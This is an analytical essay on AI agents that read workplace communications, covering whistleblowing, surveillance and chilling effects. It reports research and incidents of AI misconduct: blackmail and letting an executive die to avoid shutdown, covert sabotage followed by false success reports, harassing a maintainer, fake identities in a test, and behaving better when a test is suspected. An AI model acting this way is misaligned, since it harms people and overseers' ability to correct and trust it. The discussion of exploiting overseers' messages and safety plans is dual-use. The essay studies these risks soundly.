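*AIs as Whistleblowers*, an essay on AI companies, argues that developers should train models to report serious misconduct through official channels. AI agents at these companies already read files, chat messages and the logs of other AI systems. As agents take over more of the research, the remaining staff may no longer know the details well enough to notice a theft or a breach of safety rules. People who do notice may keep quiet, because whistleblowers can lose their careers.

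In the essay's example, an agent improving a training system discovers that an outside account can copy unreleased models. The agent's own user opened that access and switched off the alarms. Refusing to continue would only warn the thief, and the agent may be the only one who has seen the evidence. This is the strongest case for AI whistleblowing, and the rule of raising concerns with the user offers no good way to handle it.

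False accusations are the obvious danger. The essay accepts that agents could send so many mistaken reports that reviewers would miss the real ones. It proposes that agents investigate before reporting. If someone has deleted three safety tests, the agent should look for discussion and approval of the change, and it may find that better tests have replaced them. Until evaluations have shown how reliable the reports are, reviewers should act on them as little as possible.

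Investigating works well for changes to software, where the reasons are usually on record, but it would work less well for a remark in one of Ruth's emails. The agent would also read more of her mail because it suspects her, so the investigation would intrude on her privacy even if it cleared her.

The essay answers the privacy objection by saying that agents use only the permissions they already have, and that AI companies are planning much wider monitoring anyway. But Ruth's firm gave its agent access to her mail so that it could list her tasks, and many people would say that using the same access to inform on her breaks the terms on which she shared it. The argument about wider monitoring applies only to organisations that have decided to watch everybody, and in other firms an agent that reports on staff would be a large change.

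The essay leaves open when an agent should report outside the organisation, because confidentiality is harder to protect once a report leaves it. An internal channel keeps mistakes contained, but it fails if the people in charge of it are involved in the wrongdoing. In the Atlas simulation, the agent had used every internal route and the leadership had dismissed its concern. If a model must stop there, it will sometimes stay silent about a real cover-up, but if it may go further, it has to judge for itself when its superiors are acting in bad faith, and it may know only some of the facts.

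An AI accuser is also not accountable the way a person is. Ruth could ask a human accuser what he saw and whether he had a grudge, and he would risk his reputation if he lied. A reviewer can question an agent and read its logs, but the explanation may not match what produced the report, and a second run might reach the opposite result, as it did with Marcus. The essay adds that someone could try to ruin a colleague by planting evidence for an agent to find, and might never appear as the accuser.

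An experiment by Lynch and colleagues gives another reason to doubt such testimony. They showed models transcripts in which an AI had refused an operator's instruction on ethical grounds, and asked whether that AI had complied. When they told Claude Opus 4.8 that a "non-compliant" label would help train future models not to refuse in this way, it wrongly answered "compliant" in 74% of calls. When they reversed the stated consequences, it did so in 3%. Stricter definitions greatly reduced the errors. The results show that a model's account of what happened can depend on what it is told the answer will be used for, but the test concerned the conduct of another AI, so it doesn't show that a model would misreport an employee's conduct.

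The proposal would also require the agent to keep some things secret from its users. If it suspects a user, it would carry on with the task as normal and record the evidence where only reviewers and monitoring systems could see it. The essay concedes that this hidden workspace could give a misaligned AI a place to scheme. The workspace would also make it hard for an honest employee to trust the agent's answer when she asks whether it has reported her.

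For now, Anthropic treats whistleblowing by its models as unintended. The essay quotes the documentation for Opus 4.7, in which the company advises against giving the model powerful tools where it may see apparent evidence of serious institutional wrongdoing. Businesses will find this advice hard to follow because they can't know in advance what their mailboxes contain, but they can at least keep the model from writing to outsiders.

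A firm could also specify what the agent should report and to whom. SurveilBench offers some support for this. When the system prompt set out a clear procedure, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose its recipients much more carefully and sent most minor matters to someone inside the organisation. But the prompt also set a low threshold for reporting. With this prompt, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro sent reports in most scenarios, though they had reported nobody when left to their own judgement.

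## When the people observed can correct or stop the system

Unlike Ruth, Tom can correct the surveying firm's agent or shut it down, and the agent can read the mailbox he uses to write to colleagues about it. In one week his messages might mention a test he has planned for Thursday, his doubts about the accuracy of the agent's summaries, and the date he hopes to replace it with another product.

A test is much less useful if the system knows about it beforehand, because Tom can't tell whether it would have behaved the same way otherwise. A message about his doubts shows that he is undecided and what might persuade him. A decision to replace the agent includes a date and usually the name of the person in charge. A system might use this information if it had an aim that Tom's decisions could obstruct, whereas an agent that only did its work would have no use for it.

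### What a system with its own aims could gain

The argument that such a system would benefit from reading its overseers' messages has five premises:

1. The system can open the messages in which its overseers discuss it.
2. It can recognise which messages concern it and what they mean.
3. It has an aim that correction or shutdown would obstruct.
4. The messages show it a way to protect that aim that it would not otherwise have found.
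5. It takes that way instead of accepting the overseers' decision.

Access depends on how the agent is configured, and the surveying firm's agent already has it. Current models can also understand such messages. An email that names the agent and gives a date for its replacement is much easier to interpret than the scattered evidence in SurveilBench.

The evidence is weakest for the claim that deployed systems have aims of their own. In experiments, researchers have usually supplied the aim, in the system prompt or in the history of a fictional workplace. But the argument doesn't require a system that values its own survival. As with Colossus, an assigned goal would be enough, because an agent that Tom switches off on Thursday can't complete a report due on Friday. This explains why a system might resist correction, but it doesn't show that present models do.

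Experiments have tested whether models find a way to use such messages and then act on it, and the results vary a good deal between models.

A model can do harm without aiming to. If it behaves differently when something suggests a test, and Tom's mail reveals when the tests are, his results will be misleading and he may never find out.

### The blackmail experiment

In 2025, Anthropic tested models in a fictional company called Summit Bridge. Willison, in *Agentic Misalignment*, describes the model's role as an email oversight agent that viewed and processed all of the company's mail. From this mail it could learn that the company was about to shut it down and replace it with a model less in line with its values, and that Kyle Johnson, the executive in charge of the replacement, was having an affair.

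In some versions, the researchers told the model that its primary goal was to serve American interests. They deliberately left it no harmless way to achieve its goal, then counted how often it threatened to reveal the affair unless Johnson cancelled the replacement.

They tested 16 models, and models from every developer at least sometimes resorted to harmful behaviour such as blackmail or leaking secrets to a competitor. The table shows how often five of the models did so in two scenarios, with 100 runs for each result.

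| Model | Blackmailed the executive | Let the executive die |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 90% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 54% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 94% |

In the second scenario, which the researchers called highly unrealistic, Johnson is trapped in a server room with too little oxygen and a temperature of 67°C. An automatic alert is about to call the emergency services, and the model can cancel it. The model can infer that he is inside from data that many buildings collect. The door log shows him entering but not leaving, a badge reader inside has recorded three attempts to get out, and a sensor has detected movement.

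The researchers also ran a version in which the model had no reason to let Johnson die, and they excluded any model that cancelled the alert in more than 1% of those runs. The conflict with Johnson therefore explains the cancellations in the table. In the runs with the conflict, Claude Sonnet 3.7 never cancelled the alert, GPT-4.5 did so in 7% of runs, and Claude Sonnet 4 in 22%.

The affair had nothing to do with the replacement, but the system could use it as leverage because it could read about both in the same mail. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026), which reran the blackmail scenario, includes a transcript in which the model calls Johnson's personal situation "a lever" and gives him 30 minutes to cancel the shutdown. Anthropic said in 2025 that it knew of no case like this in real use.

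### Training models not to do it

Anthropic has since trained its models not to blackmail anyone, at least in this test. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, every Claude model from Haiku 4.5 onwards has scored zero for blackmail. In a longer technical account, also titled *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) explain what they think caused the behaviour and which changes reduced it.

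Most of the safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of conversations without tools, so it gave them little guidance on how to act as agents. Kutasov and colleagues think the models fell back on what they had learned about AI behaviour from their original training text, which includes a lot of science fiction. A related test supports this explanation. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, as if its safety training applied mainly to a character called Claude.

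The researchers first trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant resisted temptations much like those in the tests. Its average rate of misconduct across three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) fell only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the transcripts also explained its ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%. With nearly three times as much of this text, it fell to about 1%.

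A quite different set of examples did about as well with only 3 million tokens, compared with 85 million of the earlier kind. In these conversations, the user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice, so the AI itself had nothing to resist. The quality of the advice was critical. In the last step of preparing the examples, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of the values and character the model should have. When the researchers left this step out, the misconduct rate was 19%.

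Training a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well also reduced its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. Adding tool descriptions to ordinary safety training produced a smaller improvement, even though the model never needed the tools.

Fairly modest changes in training had a large effect on whether capable models used what they read against their overseers, so such behavior isn't inevitable. It is less clear how much a score of zero shows about a model's behavior in other situations. Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 are the only released models that Anthropic trained on scenarios resembling the test. Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero, but it misbehaved in situations unlike its training far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did.

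Haiku 4.5's score is particularly doubtful. Willison quotes the system card Anthropic published with the model, in which the company chose not to report full results from these scenarios. The model had often remarked that it was being tested, so Anthropic did not trust its behaviour to represent what it would do in a real situation.

The zeros from later models are more informative because Anthropic did not train them on similar scenarios, but those models may have read about the experiment. Kutasov and colleagues can rule this out for Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, whose original training came before Anthropic published the scenario, but they do not say the same of newer models.

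They also say that a result of zero on these tests doesn't guarantee safety elsewhere. They worked mainly with small and medium-sized models, and the methods may become less effective as models grow more capable. Other developers may not get the same results. Anthropic's audits can't yet rule out situations in which Claude would choose to take catastrophic action on its own.

### A research agent that read its overseers' messages

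In one simulation by Lynch and colleagues, which doesn't involve blackmail or anyone's private life, Gemini 3.1 Pro plays the main research agent on a fictional Google DeepMind project. The team plans to remove some internal features from an AI model. The agent has objected because it believes the model could then no longer withdraw its consent. It finds these objections in the team's Slack history, along with a colleague's unresolved doubts and a message from Maya, the project lead, who has restricted where the agent may post and told it, "The decision is made."

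The agent concludes that if it cancelled the experiment openly, the team would probably restart it, so it secretly alters the experiment to make the planned change have no effect, then reports a success. When Maya later asks specific questions about the run, it admits what it did.

Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened without permission in 19 of 20 runs and concealed this in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 intervened covertly once, and none of the ten other models did in 200 runs. Open intervention was much more common. Claude Opus 4.6 blocked or changed the experiment without permission in 13 of its 20 runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 11, but both told the team. Claude Opus 4.7 intervened in only two of its runs. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 never blackmail anyone in the older test, so a good score on blackmail evidently doesn't mean that a model will accept an overseer's decision.

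The overseers' messages seem to have influenced the agent here. It had just read them, and its stated reasoning refers to what the team would do if it cancelled the run. But that reasoning may not reflect what produced its behaviour, and Lynch and colleagues gave the agent its aim by writing its objections into the project's history.

### The matplotlib case

In February 2026, an AI agent operating outside any laboratory attacked someone who had rejected its work. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a charting library for the Python programming language, reviews proposed changes. An account using the name MJ Rathbun proposed a minor speed improvement. Shambaugh recognised it as the work of an AI agent and closed the proposal, citing a rule that contributions must come from people.

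*An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Willison, 2026) recounts that the agent responded with a link to a blog post it had written about Shambaugh. The post accused him of prejudice and "gatekeeping". *Incident 1373* (AI Incident Database, 2026) reports that the agent had researched Shambaugh before writing the post and that he disputed some of its claims. The agent later published an apology but left the original post up.

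Shambaugh had only limited oversight of the agent. He could keep its code out of one project, but he could not change its instructions or shut it down, and for days he did not know who could.

Shambaugh examined the agent's public activity to find out how independently it had acted. In his own account, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), he reports that it worked continuously for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours after starting. Software was clearly doing most of the work, but a person could still have given the agent a single instruction just before the post appeared.

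The operator then came forward anonymously. In the statement Shambaugh published, the operator described the agent as a social experiment to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on OpenClaw, a program that gives a language model tools and broad permission to act, and used models from several providers in turn. The operator had told it to find and fix bugs and to blog frequently about its work. When the agent mentioned someone's comment, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

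The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and claimed to have told the agent afterwards only that it "should act more professional". The statement also says "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", which undermines the denial, though the operator probably left out the word "not". The operator released no private logs, so nobody can check the account against them. The operator also did not explain why the agent kept running for six days after the attack.

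A file called a "soul" document set out the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and contained an instruction not to back down if it was right. The agent was allowed to edit the file, and the operator did not know when the line "Don't stand down" first appeared. The file also contained instructions not to be an asshole and not to leak private information, so it was not an instruction to do harm. Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was, with none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safety training.

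Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent wrote and published the attack without direction or approval, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that a person was pretending to be an agent. The writing style and the speed of the research suggest a model produced the post. But the operator is anonymous, had a reason to minimise their part, and could have invented both the statement and the file. Willison thought an OpenClaw agent might do this unprompted, but also that a person could easily have told it to.

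If the operator ordered the attack, the case shows that harassing someone with an agent now takes little effort and is hard to trace. If the operator did not, a mild personality file and very little supervision were enough for the agent to attack a person who had obstructed it. Either way, the operator bears much of the responsibility, because they gave the agent a blog, its own accounts and permission to answer critics without asking first.

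### Fake identities in a government test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a more serious attempt to influence a maintainer. Its *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, covers tests in which agents had to solve cybersecurity challenges on simulated networks. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

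In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project, which it seems to have mistaken for part of the exercise. It researched the project's maintainers, created fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. The attempt failed because a human maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm. But AISI says that in several of the 19 cases, the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being alert.

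Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. AISI had deliberately given it internet access, switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, and not forbidden it to approach people. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the challenge appear impossible within the rules. The faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation, since agents also misbehaved in runs with the instructions they needed.

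Willison (2026), in *Incident Report*, finds it unsurprising that agents attacked real targets, given the internet access and missing filters. In the passages he quotes from its technical paper, AISI is unsure how far the model understood that the people were real. One agent took most of the 19 actions in a single long sequence, so 10 runs in 122 is a poor estimate of how often this would happen elsewhere.

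This agent had an assigned task and seems to have treated the maintainer's approval as a step towards completing it. Unlike the model in the blackmail test, it was not facing replacement, so the case supports the claim that an ordinary goal can bring an agent into conflict with someone who can refuse it something.

### Whether the experiments are too contrived

Few companies will have an agent that learns of its own shutdown and its overseer's affair at about the same time. Anthropic acknowledged that its prompts placed many important facts next to each other. This may have produced a "Chekhov's gun" effect, in which a model uses a detail because stories rarely include one without a reason. Lynch and colleagues also deliberately searched for failures and adjusted their sabotage scenario against particular models, especially Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The surveying firm therefore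 can't use the 96% in one experiment or the 19 runs out of 20 in the other to estimate how likely its agent is to do such things.

However, an agent's searches could bring the same facts together in a real office. If the surveying firm's agent looked up everything Tom had written that month, it might retrieve his plans to replace it along with messages about his marriage. These would be next to each other in the model's context even if they were hundreds of emails apart in his mailbox.

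Contrived tests can also make a model look safer than it is, if it recognises them and behaves better. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed far more often when it stated in its reasoning that the situation was real. Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no such pattern in the sabotage scenario. It acted covertly in 7 of the 12 runs in which it mentioned a possible test and in 4 of the other 8, but there were too few runs for that difference to mean much. Researchers can't simply adjust a test result up or down to get the real-world rate.

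The two cases with maintainers answer part of the objection because the people and the software projects were real. But neither agent read an overseer's private messages, and one was being tested with its usual safeguards removed. All the evidence that an agent would use its overseers' mail against them comes from simulations.

### Whether to keep safety plans secret from AI systems

Researchers publish many of their plans for testing and controlling AI systems, so a model may learn about them during training or find them on the web. In 2022, Peter S. Park argued that AI systems would be able to read these plans and that a misaligned one, whose aims conflict with those of the people in charge, could exploit them. A month later, he reported that the newly released ChatGPT had confirmed his prediction because it listed, at his request, ways an AI might exploit various published safety plans.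 This showed that a model could write about the subject on request, but not that it would use the plans for its own purposes.

Agents can find the people who study them. Tom's Guide's *This isn't a Turing test scenario*, drawing on a New York Times report, describes agents that emailed researchers about their published work. One asked Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, to help pay for its continued existence. The article reports no threats in the messages and doesn't establish what the agents' operators had told them to do.

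Park's critics replied that secrecy would help only against a misaligned system that could do serious damage with the plans but not without them. They expected few systems to fall within that range of capability. Park thought the range might be wider if AI improved slowly. The AISI case somewhat supports his view. The agent was capable enough to research a maintainer and invent supporters for its code, yet a careful reviewer could stop it. An agent at that level might benefit from knowing what reviewers look for.

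Secrecy would hinder research. Kutasov and colleagues hope that other companies will use their training methods, which would be impossible if Anthropic kept them secret. Lynch and colleagues published all 240 transcripts from the sabotage scenario, so anyone can check whether the model classified them correctly. AISI disclosed its mistakes so that other testers could avoid them. Without such publications, outsiders would have to take a company's word that its models are safe, and newcomers would find it hard to enter the field.

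The case for secrecy is stronger for exact test questions. Another paper called *Position*, about how outsiders should evaluate companies' AI systems, explains that a test becomes much less useful once its questions enter a model's training data. The blackmail scenario has this problem because Anthropic released its full code, so a newer model that behaves well in it may do so because it recognises the story. The same paper also gives reasons for keeping methods and scoring rules from the developer.

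Researchers can ask developers not to train on a document by marking it with a canary string, a distinctive piece of text. This works only if developers cooperate, and even then an agent with a web browser can open the document online.

Outside testing can go ahead while each side keeps some information secret. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial by AISI, Anthropic and OpenMined, an organisation that works on privacy technology. They put a model and a set of biology questions in a secure enclave, a protected computing environment that could prove it had run only the test code both sides had approved. The design let AISI keep the questions private and Anthropic keep the model's internal parameters private. The test took less than two hours, but it was a rehearsal with public questions and GPT-2, an old public model. The method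 can keep questions from the developer, and so out of the next model's training data, but it can't hide a question from the model that is answering it.

Withholding all safety research from models could also make them less useful to safety researchers and perhaps less safe. In experiments by Kutasov and colleagues, documents describing how an AI should behave made blackmail less common. A developer can train a model on such documents without revealing the schedule of next week's tests.

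The surveying firm can keep its plans private much more easily. Only a few of Tom's colleagues need to know when he will test or replace the agent, and he can write to them from an account the agent has no permission to open, as long as they use such accounts too.

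## How being monitored changes what people say and do

Tom discusses the agent's replacement from an account it can't open, as a deliberate precaution. His colleagues may change what they write without planning to. Ruth, for example, might leave her doubts about a colleague's measurements out of a message just because she isn't sure who will read it.

Researchers say monitoring has a chilling effect when people refrain from lawful speech or action because they believe someone may be observing them. A firm can cause this by announcing monitoring, even if it never looks at the results. If it reads every mailbox in secret, there may be no chilling effect until somebody finds out. *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication* (Festic, Büchi and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to a 1975 paper by White and Zimbardo, who argued that people want to be anonymous when their surroundings feel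 threatening, and censor themselves to become less noticeable.

### Measuring what people leave out

It is hard to measure how much monitoring silences people, because messages they decide not to write leave no record. The Benton Institute's *Snowden's disclosures about NSA spying had a scary effect on free speech* asks, "How do you count all the conversations that weren't had?" A drop in messages can also have a cause unrelated to monitoring. If complaints in a chat channel fall by a third after an AI assistant joins it, the staff may be holding back, or the problem they were complaining about, such as broken heating, may have been fixed.

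Researchers can study self-censorship by asking people whether they hold back. Festic and colleagues cite a 2020 survey by Latzer and colleagues of 1,202 Swiss internet users, in which between 20% and 45% reported holding back, depending on the activity. But such answers show only what people believe about their own behaviour. People also tend to behave differently when they know researchers are studying them, so a study of self-censorship can change the behaviour it is meant to measure. Researchers can avoid this by using records from before the study began or by hiding the study's purpose.

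### Wikipedia after the Snowden disclosures

In June 2013, newspapers published documents that Edward Snowden had leaked about the US government's internet surveillance. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, used Wikipedia's traffic records to test whether readers then avoided sensitive subjects. He chose 48 English articles that matched terrorism keywords, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack", from a Department of Homeland Security document. He added up the articles' views for each month from January 2012 to August 2014, over 81 million in all.

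The average month after the disclosures had about 19% fewer views than the average month before. To separate a sudden change from an existing trend, Penney fitted an interrupted time series, a model with separate trend lines before and after an event:

views = β₀ + β₁ × time + β₂ × intervention + β₃ × postslope + error

Here β₀ is the starting level, β₁ is the monthly trend before June 2013, β₂ is the sudden change at that point, and β₃ is the change in the trend afterwards. The table gives β₂ for several groups of articles.

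| Articles | Sudden change in June 2013 |
|---|---|
| 48 on terrorism | Down by over 30% |
| 47 on terrorism, without "Hamas" | Down by just under 25% |
| 30 on terrorism that raters found most sensitive | Down by about 25% |
| All of English Wikipedia | Down by 15% |
| 23 on domestic security, before a statistical correction | Down by about 20% |
| The same 23, after the correction | No significant change |

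Penney left out "Hamas" because two wars in Gaza had sharply increased its traffic. Without it, the trend also reversed, from 41,421 more views each month to 26,092 fewer, and he suggests that the chilling effect may have been lasting. The change in trend was not statistically significant when "Hamas" was included, so the evidence for a lasting drop is weaker than the evidence for a sudden one.

Since Wikipedia as a whole lost 15% of its views in the same month, Penney attributes only about 10 percentage points of the drop to the sensitive subject matter. The domestic security articles are a closer comparison, because they attract similar readers but give them less to worry about. Compared with the traffic the model predicted, these articles at first seemed to have lost nearly as much as the terrorism articles. When Penney corrected for autocorrelation, the tendency of one month's traffic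 to resemble the next, the drop in the security articles disappeared but the drop in the terrorism articles remained. In Penney's April 2016 draft, which used a slightly different set of security articles, those articles showed almost no drop even without that correction. The comparison supports him, but less firmly than the headline figure of 30% suggests.

The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) points out that he counted only views from desktop computers, while readers were moving to phones. A gradual move can't explain a sudden drop, but it could explain some of the later decline. His figures for Wikipedia as a whole include phones, so they don't correct for the shift away from desktops.

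Penney also asked 415 internet users how likely they would be to avoid each subject if they knew the government was monitoring them. The average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, slightly below the midpoint. He could not tell whether the missing readers had found the same information elsewhere.

The study then became evidence in a lawsuit over the surveillance brought by the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. The Supreme Court had ruled in 2013 that a person's own fear of surveillance was not enough to bring such a case. Penney submitted an analysis of Wikipedia traffic in 2018, and the Justice Department asked a statistician to review it (*Salzberg Declaration*). In the *Second Salzberg Declaration*, Salzberg (2019) objects that the comparison articles were unsuitable, that data ending in July 2014 can't show an effect in later years, and that nothing ties the drop to Upstream,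 the programme at issue.

Penney (2019) replies in *Second Penney Declaration* that Salzberg departed from the standard method and plotted all 48 articles on a scale so large that most of their lines were invisible. These points defend the finding of a sudden drop but do not address the later years or Upstream. The objection about Upstream matters a good deal in a lawsuit but much less in the study of chilling effects, because a reader can avoid an article without knowing which programme might record the visit.

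### An experiment that hid its purpose

Festic and colleagues ran an experiment that randomly varied whether people read about surveillance. Over six weeks in 2023, 827 internet users in German-speaking Switzerland received 19 prompts, each with a notification and a news article on a sensitive subject. Each time, they had a 70% chance of getting versions that mentioned the collection of personal data. For example, one article described a new abortion ban in some US states, and the surveillance version described women deleting period-tracking apps because of the ban. The participants thought the study was about how they read news.

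When people had just read about data collection, their comfort with sharing an opinion online fell by 0.17 points on a five-point scale. That is about half the gap between men and women in the same study. The odds that they felt comfortable fell by 13% for searching for information on the subject and by 23% for answering a personal question about it.

The researchers also compared people who happened to receive more of these articles with people who received fewer. Those who received more were less comfortable searching, but there was no clear difference in the other two outcomes. Most participants received a similar number of articles, so this was a weak test of whether the effect builds up.

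The effects were small partly because people already felt watched online. Participants rated this feeling at 3.69 out of 5 after the ordinary articles and 3.77 after the others. The experiment therefore measured the effect of a reminder, and introducing monitoring where there had been none might have a larger effect. Some of the stories also described particular dangers, which could have made people cautious about the subject itself.

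Earlier studies that Festic and colleagues summarise had mixed results. Marthews and Tucker found fewer Google searches for sensitive terms after the Snowden disclosures. Maaß and colleagues examined over seven million Facebook comments from before and after a German law against online hate took effect, and found slightly more deleted comments but no other sign of self-censorship. In Hong Kong, Mak and colleagues found no direct chilling effect from the national security law on what people expressed. Opponents of the government feared the law more, but this led them to guard their privacy and participate more in politics.

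### Monitoring at work

None of these people were being watched by an employer, who can promote or dismiss them. For decades, psychologists have studied employers' use of technology to observe, record and analyse how people do their jobs, which they call electronic performance monitoring.

*The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) is a meta-analysis that combines 233 effect sizes from 70 independent samples. In his dissertation, which includes this work, Siegel describes earlier research as finding that monitoring had mostly negative effects on well-being and attitudes to work but positive effects on performance.

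The benefit to performance seems to depend on how an employer monitors. *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2022) took the characteristics of the monitoring into account. An earlier version, *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, reports that monitoring without an explicit purpose brought no gain in performance. Workers had more positive attitudes when the monitoring was more transparent and less invasive. However, employers who explain their monitoring may also treat staff better in other ways, so openness may not explain all of these differences.

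Some of the evidence that monitoring improves performance comes from call centres. *The Invisible Eye* reports that call quality was higher when employees were assessed more often, which may be because they got more feedback. Frequent assessment also suits a job made up of short, similar tasks that a supervisor can score. A surveyor who spends a month on a difficult site has no such tasks to score, and counting her messages would be a poor substitute.

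In *Algorithmic surveillance and workers' compliance*, van Zoonen, von Bonsdorff and van der Heijden (2025) studied how crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks through online platforms, decide whether to comply with surveillance, change their behaviour or resist. They surveyed 435 European crowdworkers three times. Van Zoonen and von Bonsdorff found that surveillance was associated with less trust, a weaker sense of fairness and more concern about privacy, especially when the system judged data without its context. A survey can't fully establish what caused what, and these workers have no office or colleagues. But context is just as likely to be lost in a firm, for example when its AI agent reads a joke about selling the client list.

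### Safety, fairness and misconduct

Employers also justify monitoring on grounds other than performance. *Electronic performance monitoring in the digital workplace*, a review of more than thirty years of research, names worker safety as a benefit of digital technology, and stress and lower job satisfaction as possible harms of the monitoring it enables. The safety case for monitoring is strongest when a sensor detects a physical danger, such as gas in a trench, which doesn't require reading anyone's mail.

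The argument for fairness is that software can apply the same rules to everyone, whereas a manager remembers some people's mistakes better than others'. The crowdworkers' weaker sense of fairness doesn't refute this, because a system can treat people consistently and still seem unfair to them. It may also consistently misjudge certain employees, for instance if it counts hours at a keyboard and some staff work mainly outdoors.

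Tests such as SurveilBench provide some evidence that monitoring can detect misconduct early, though searches for insider threats can also produce many false suspects. Neither kind of test shows that monitored organisations have less wrongdoing.

Monitoring might also deter misconduct. Deterrence and chilling effects work in similar ways because both depend on people believing that someone may be watching. The same AI agent might discourage one employee from backdating a survey and another from complaining about her manager. The firm wants only the first effect, but it can't easily make its staff feel watched in some conversations and not in others.

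### Algorithms and human observers

Evidence is mixed on whether people mind being monitored by software less than by a person. They might mind it less because software doesn't gossip or think less of anyone. Raveendhran and Fast (2021) found that people accept tracking more readily when they believe that only technology is involved, and suggest that tracking then feels more like feedback and less like control. But in experiments published in 2024, people felt less autonomy under algorithmic surveillance than under human surveillance and resisted it more. Resistance can mean criticising the system or deliberately doing what it forbids.

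The two results contradict each other less than they seem to, because agreeing to be tracked is different from living with the tracking. People may accept a step counter or a writing assistant in advance because no colleague will see the results, then resent a system that keeps correcting them. The purpose of the tracking probably matters too. Ruth can use or ignore software that shows her how long she spends on email, but she can't ignore it if it also ranks her for redundancy. She may then prefer to be judged by a manager, to whom she can explain a slow month.

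Another possible difference is whether a human will see the results later. Raveendhran and Fast's explanation depends on what people believe, "rightly or wrongly", about who is watching. An assistant that reads workplace chat can easily mislead people about this, because software does the reading but a chief executive can ask it what employees are upset about. Staff who wrote freely because no person seemed to be listening might feel deceived when they learned this. An experiment that independently varied the purpose, the human audience and the chance to reply could test these explanations.

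### A research group with an AI assistant

Suppose eight researchers let an AI assistant read their chat channels and meeting transcripts. In their chats and meetings, they question each other's results, propose ideas that mostly fail, and occasionally complain about the head of the group.

On this evidence, the group will probably be somewhat less candid, particularly just after something reminds them that the assistant is there. How much less is uncertain, because the Swiss participants were thinking about companies and governments, while these researchers know exactly who could question the assistant about them. The effect should also depend on who can already read a message. Seven colleagues see everything in the shared channel, so the assistant may change little there, but it could matter much more in a conversation between two people.

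Some talk would probably move to channels that aren't monitored. Rosso and colleagues found that traffic to DuckDuckGo, a search engine that promises not to track its users, rose after the Snowden disclosures. In a survey of 1,801 American adults, Hampton found that people were more willing to discuss those disclosures in person than on social media. Both results, which Festic and colleagues summarize, suggest that people who avoid a monitored channel don't necessarily stay silent. If the researchers discussed their doubts over lunch, the assistant would see only their more cautious messages and might report more agreement than there was.

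The claim that the group's research would get worse is extrapolation. Mathijs De Vaan's warning that people may brainstorm less freely in public channels is plausible, but lost ideas are even harder to count than lost complaints. The assistant might also make up for any loss, for example by finding an old result that everyone had forgotten. It is also unclear whether people would get used to the assistant reading what they write. During the Swiss experiment, participants became slightly more comfortable sharing opinions but less comfortable disclosing personal information.

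The group could test for an effect by switching the assistant off in randomly chosen weeks and comparing how many objections people raise and how many private messages they send when it is on and off. Members would have to be sure that the assistant could not read the messages from those weeks later, or they might still act as if they were being monitored. With only eight people, who would all know about the test, the comparison could detect only a large change.

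## Society under a machine authority that monitors everyone

The eight researchers could discuss their doubts over lunch, and any of them could leave the group. If a government monitored everyone, people would have far fewer ways to avoid being watched. Governments have long wanted this much information, but collecting it took more watchers than almost any state could pay or trust.

### The people surveillance used to need

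East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, monitored people more extensively than most secret police forces did. In 1989 it had about 91,000 full-time staff and between 170,000 and 190,000 informers in a country of 16.4 million, or one staff member for every 180 inhabitants and one informer for about every 90. Officers had to recruit the informers, meet them in secret, write up what they said and file it on paper. Even with this many people, the Stasi could follow only a minority of the population closely.

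People who watch others also get tired, take bribes, sympathise with the people they watch, or refuse orders. On 9 November 1989, Harald Jäger, a Stasi officer at the Bornholmer Strasse border crossing in Berlin, opened the gate to a growing crowd without orders from his superiors. The Stasi knew a great deal about the opposition by then, but this knowledge was of little use without people willing to act on it. *AI-enabled coups*, an online summary of a longer report, argues that even dictators rely on other people to stay in power, because they need soldiers to use force and civil servants to govern.

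AI removes most of the human work of listening and reading. Suppose software had monitored every East German and wrongly flagged 1% of them each day, the false-alarm rate in the example of the company with three leakers. If officials spent five minutes on each of the 164,000 daily cases, the work would take about 1,700 of them working eight-hour shifts, less than 2% of the Stasi's full-time staff. The software's reading would cost less than a dollar per person per day.

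Other limits remain. People still have to make arrests and guard prisons, unless machines do that too. Cameras break, networks fail and data centres need a great deal of electricity. The data may also be worse in some ways, since an informer who knew a family could explain that a remark was a joke. A ruler who dismisses his informers comes to depend on the system that replaced them and on the few engineers who can change it. Fewer people could then refuse to cooperate, but one refusal could do far more damage than an informer's would have.

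### What informers did to East Germany

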